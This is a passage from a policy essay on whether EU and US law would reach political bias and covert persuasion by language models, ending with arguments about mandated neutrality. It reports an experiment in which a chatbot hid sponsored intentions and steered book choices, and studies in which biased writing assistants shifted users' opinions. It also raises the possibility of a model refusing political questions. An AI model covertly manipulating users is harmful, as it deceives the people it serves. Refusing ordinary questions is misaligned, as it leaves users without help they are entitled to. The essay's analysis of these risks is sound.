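These conditions exclude most of the influence that experiments have measured. In one version of the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, and 41 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, about twice the share expected by chance. That technique was deceptive and probably changed some decisions, but getting a different free book is hardly significant harm. A hidden instruction that led people to refuse medical treatment would be a much stronger case. The biased writing assistants changed people's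 opinions, but a regulator would still have to connect those opinions to a harmful decision.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can breach it without intending the harm. But an ordinary model with an unintended bias is unlikely to meet the first condition, because its text is visible and nobody has designed it to manipulate.

The Act's transparency rules for chatbots, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, require companies to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. This type of notice had no effect in the experiments. A separate duty to label AI-generated text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. European law on political advertising requires advertisers to identify the sponsor and explain any targeting, which is closer to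 the disclosure that worked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest this law as a model for persuasive chatbots, which it does not currently cover.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found little in other parts of the Act that would stop a model from biasing users' posts. Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for such bias. Makers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, which the researchers think are unlikely to include biased edits. Stricter rules apply to systems intended to influence elections, but an editing tool is not intended for that purpose.

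The Act has stricter rules on social bias in hiring. It classifies software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so the software's makers have duties on data quality, bias and human oversight whether or not they meant to discriminate. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering unintended bias in language model output. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks from the design or use of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. The law is in force and does not require intent, so it could in principle apply to X's button for explaining posts or to a search engine's AI summaries. It would not cover an assistant inside a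 word processor, and how it applies to chatbots is less clear because it was written for platforms and search engines.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that courts would treat biased edits as a systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act on present evidence, because nobody has shown that such edits affect voting or public debate. The Act also gives approved researchers a right to platform data, which could help to settle the question. But enforcement is uncertain. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data, and Tsirtsis and colleagues note that large technology companies are resisting the rules.

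| Rule | Who it covers | Would it reach an unintended lean? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on ideological neutrality | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | Mostly not, although testing could reveal one |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Anyone who supplies or uses a banned system in the EU | Very unlikely |
| AI Act, notice for chatbot users | Companies that provide chatbots | No, it reveals only that the source is an AI |
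| Digital Services Act, systemic risk | Very large platforms and search engines | Possibly, with evidence of harm to public debate |

### The case for and against mandated neutrality

Supporters of a neutrality rule can point out that people cannot easily protect themselves. Warnings failed with writing assistants, where people are least likely to notice the influence, and many leading models lean the same way, so switching to another company's product may not help. Governments have another reason to care about bias in the tools they buy, because a citizen who asks a public agency for information should not receive an argument for one party. Americans in the Stanford survey also preferred neutral answers. A regulator can demand less bias even if perfect neutrality is impossible.

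The main objection is that someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and a government has an interest in the answer. The American order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma". Supporters of those policies would see this as taking a side, and a later administration could choose a different example. Companies that depend on federal contracts might adjust their models to suit whoever is in office. If every company followed the same official standard, users would also lose the variety that now exists between models.

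Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. Some of the economic misconceptions in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment appeal more to Republicans, and others appeal more to Democrats. A model that gave both sides equal weight on whether tax cuts pay for themselves would seem fair to more people but would represent the evidence less well. The American order calls for both truth and neutrality but does not specify which should take priority. A cautious vendor could avoid the problem by making its model refuse political questions, but this would leave its users worse off.

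Requiring companies to publish their models' instructions and test results is easier to defend than requiring the models to be neutral. Outsiders could compare a model's answers with the median voter's views or with expert opinion, or check whether it treats opposing requests alike, and readers could judge which comparison matters. The tests would also detect an unintended lean, because they measure what a model does. Publication would not reduce the lean by itself, but customers and journalists could put pressure on companies whose models did badly.

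Editing tools could face a stricter rule, because the user's draft shows what the text should mean. If a company promises that its tool preserves meaning, a regulator could require it to show that the tool's edits do not push posts in one direction. The regulator could check this by having people compare drafts from both sides of a debate with the edited versions, and would not have to decide who is right about feminism or the death penalty.
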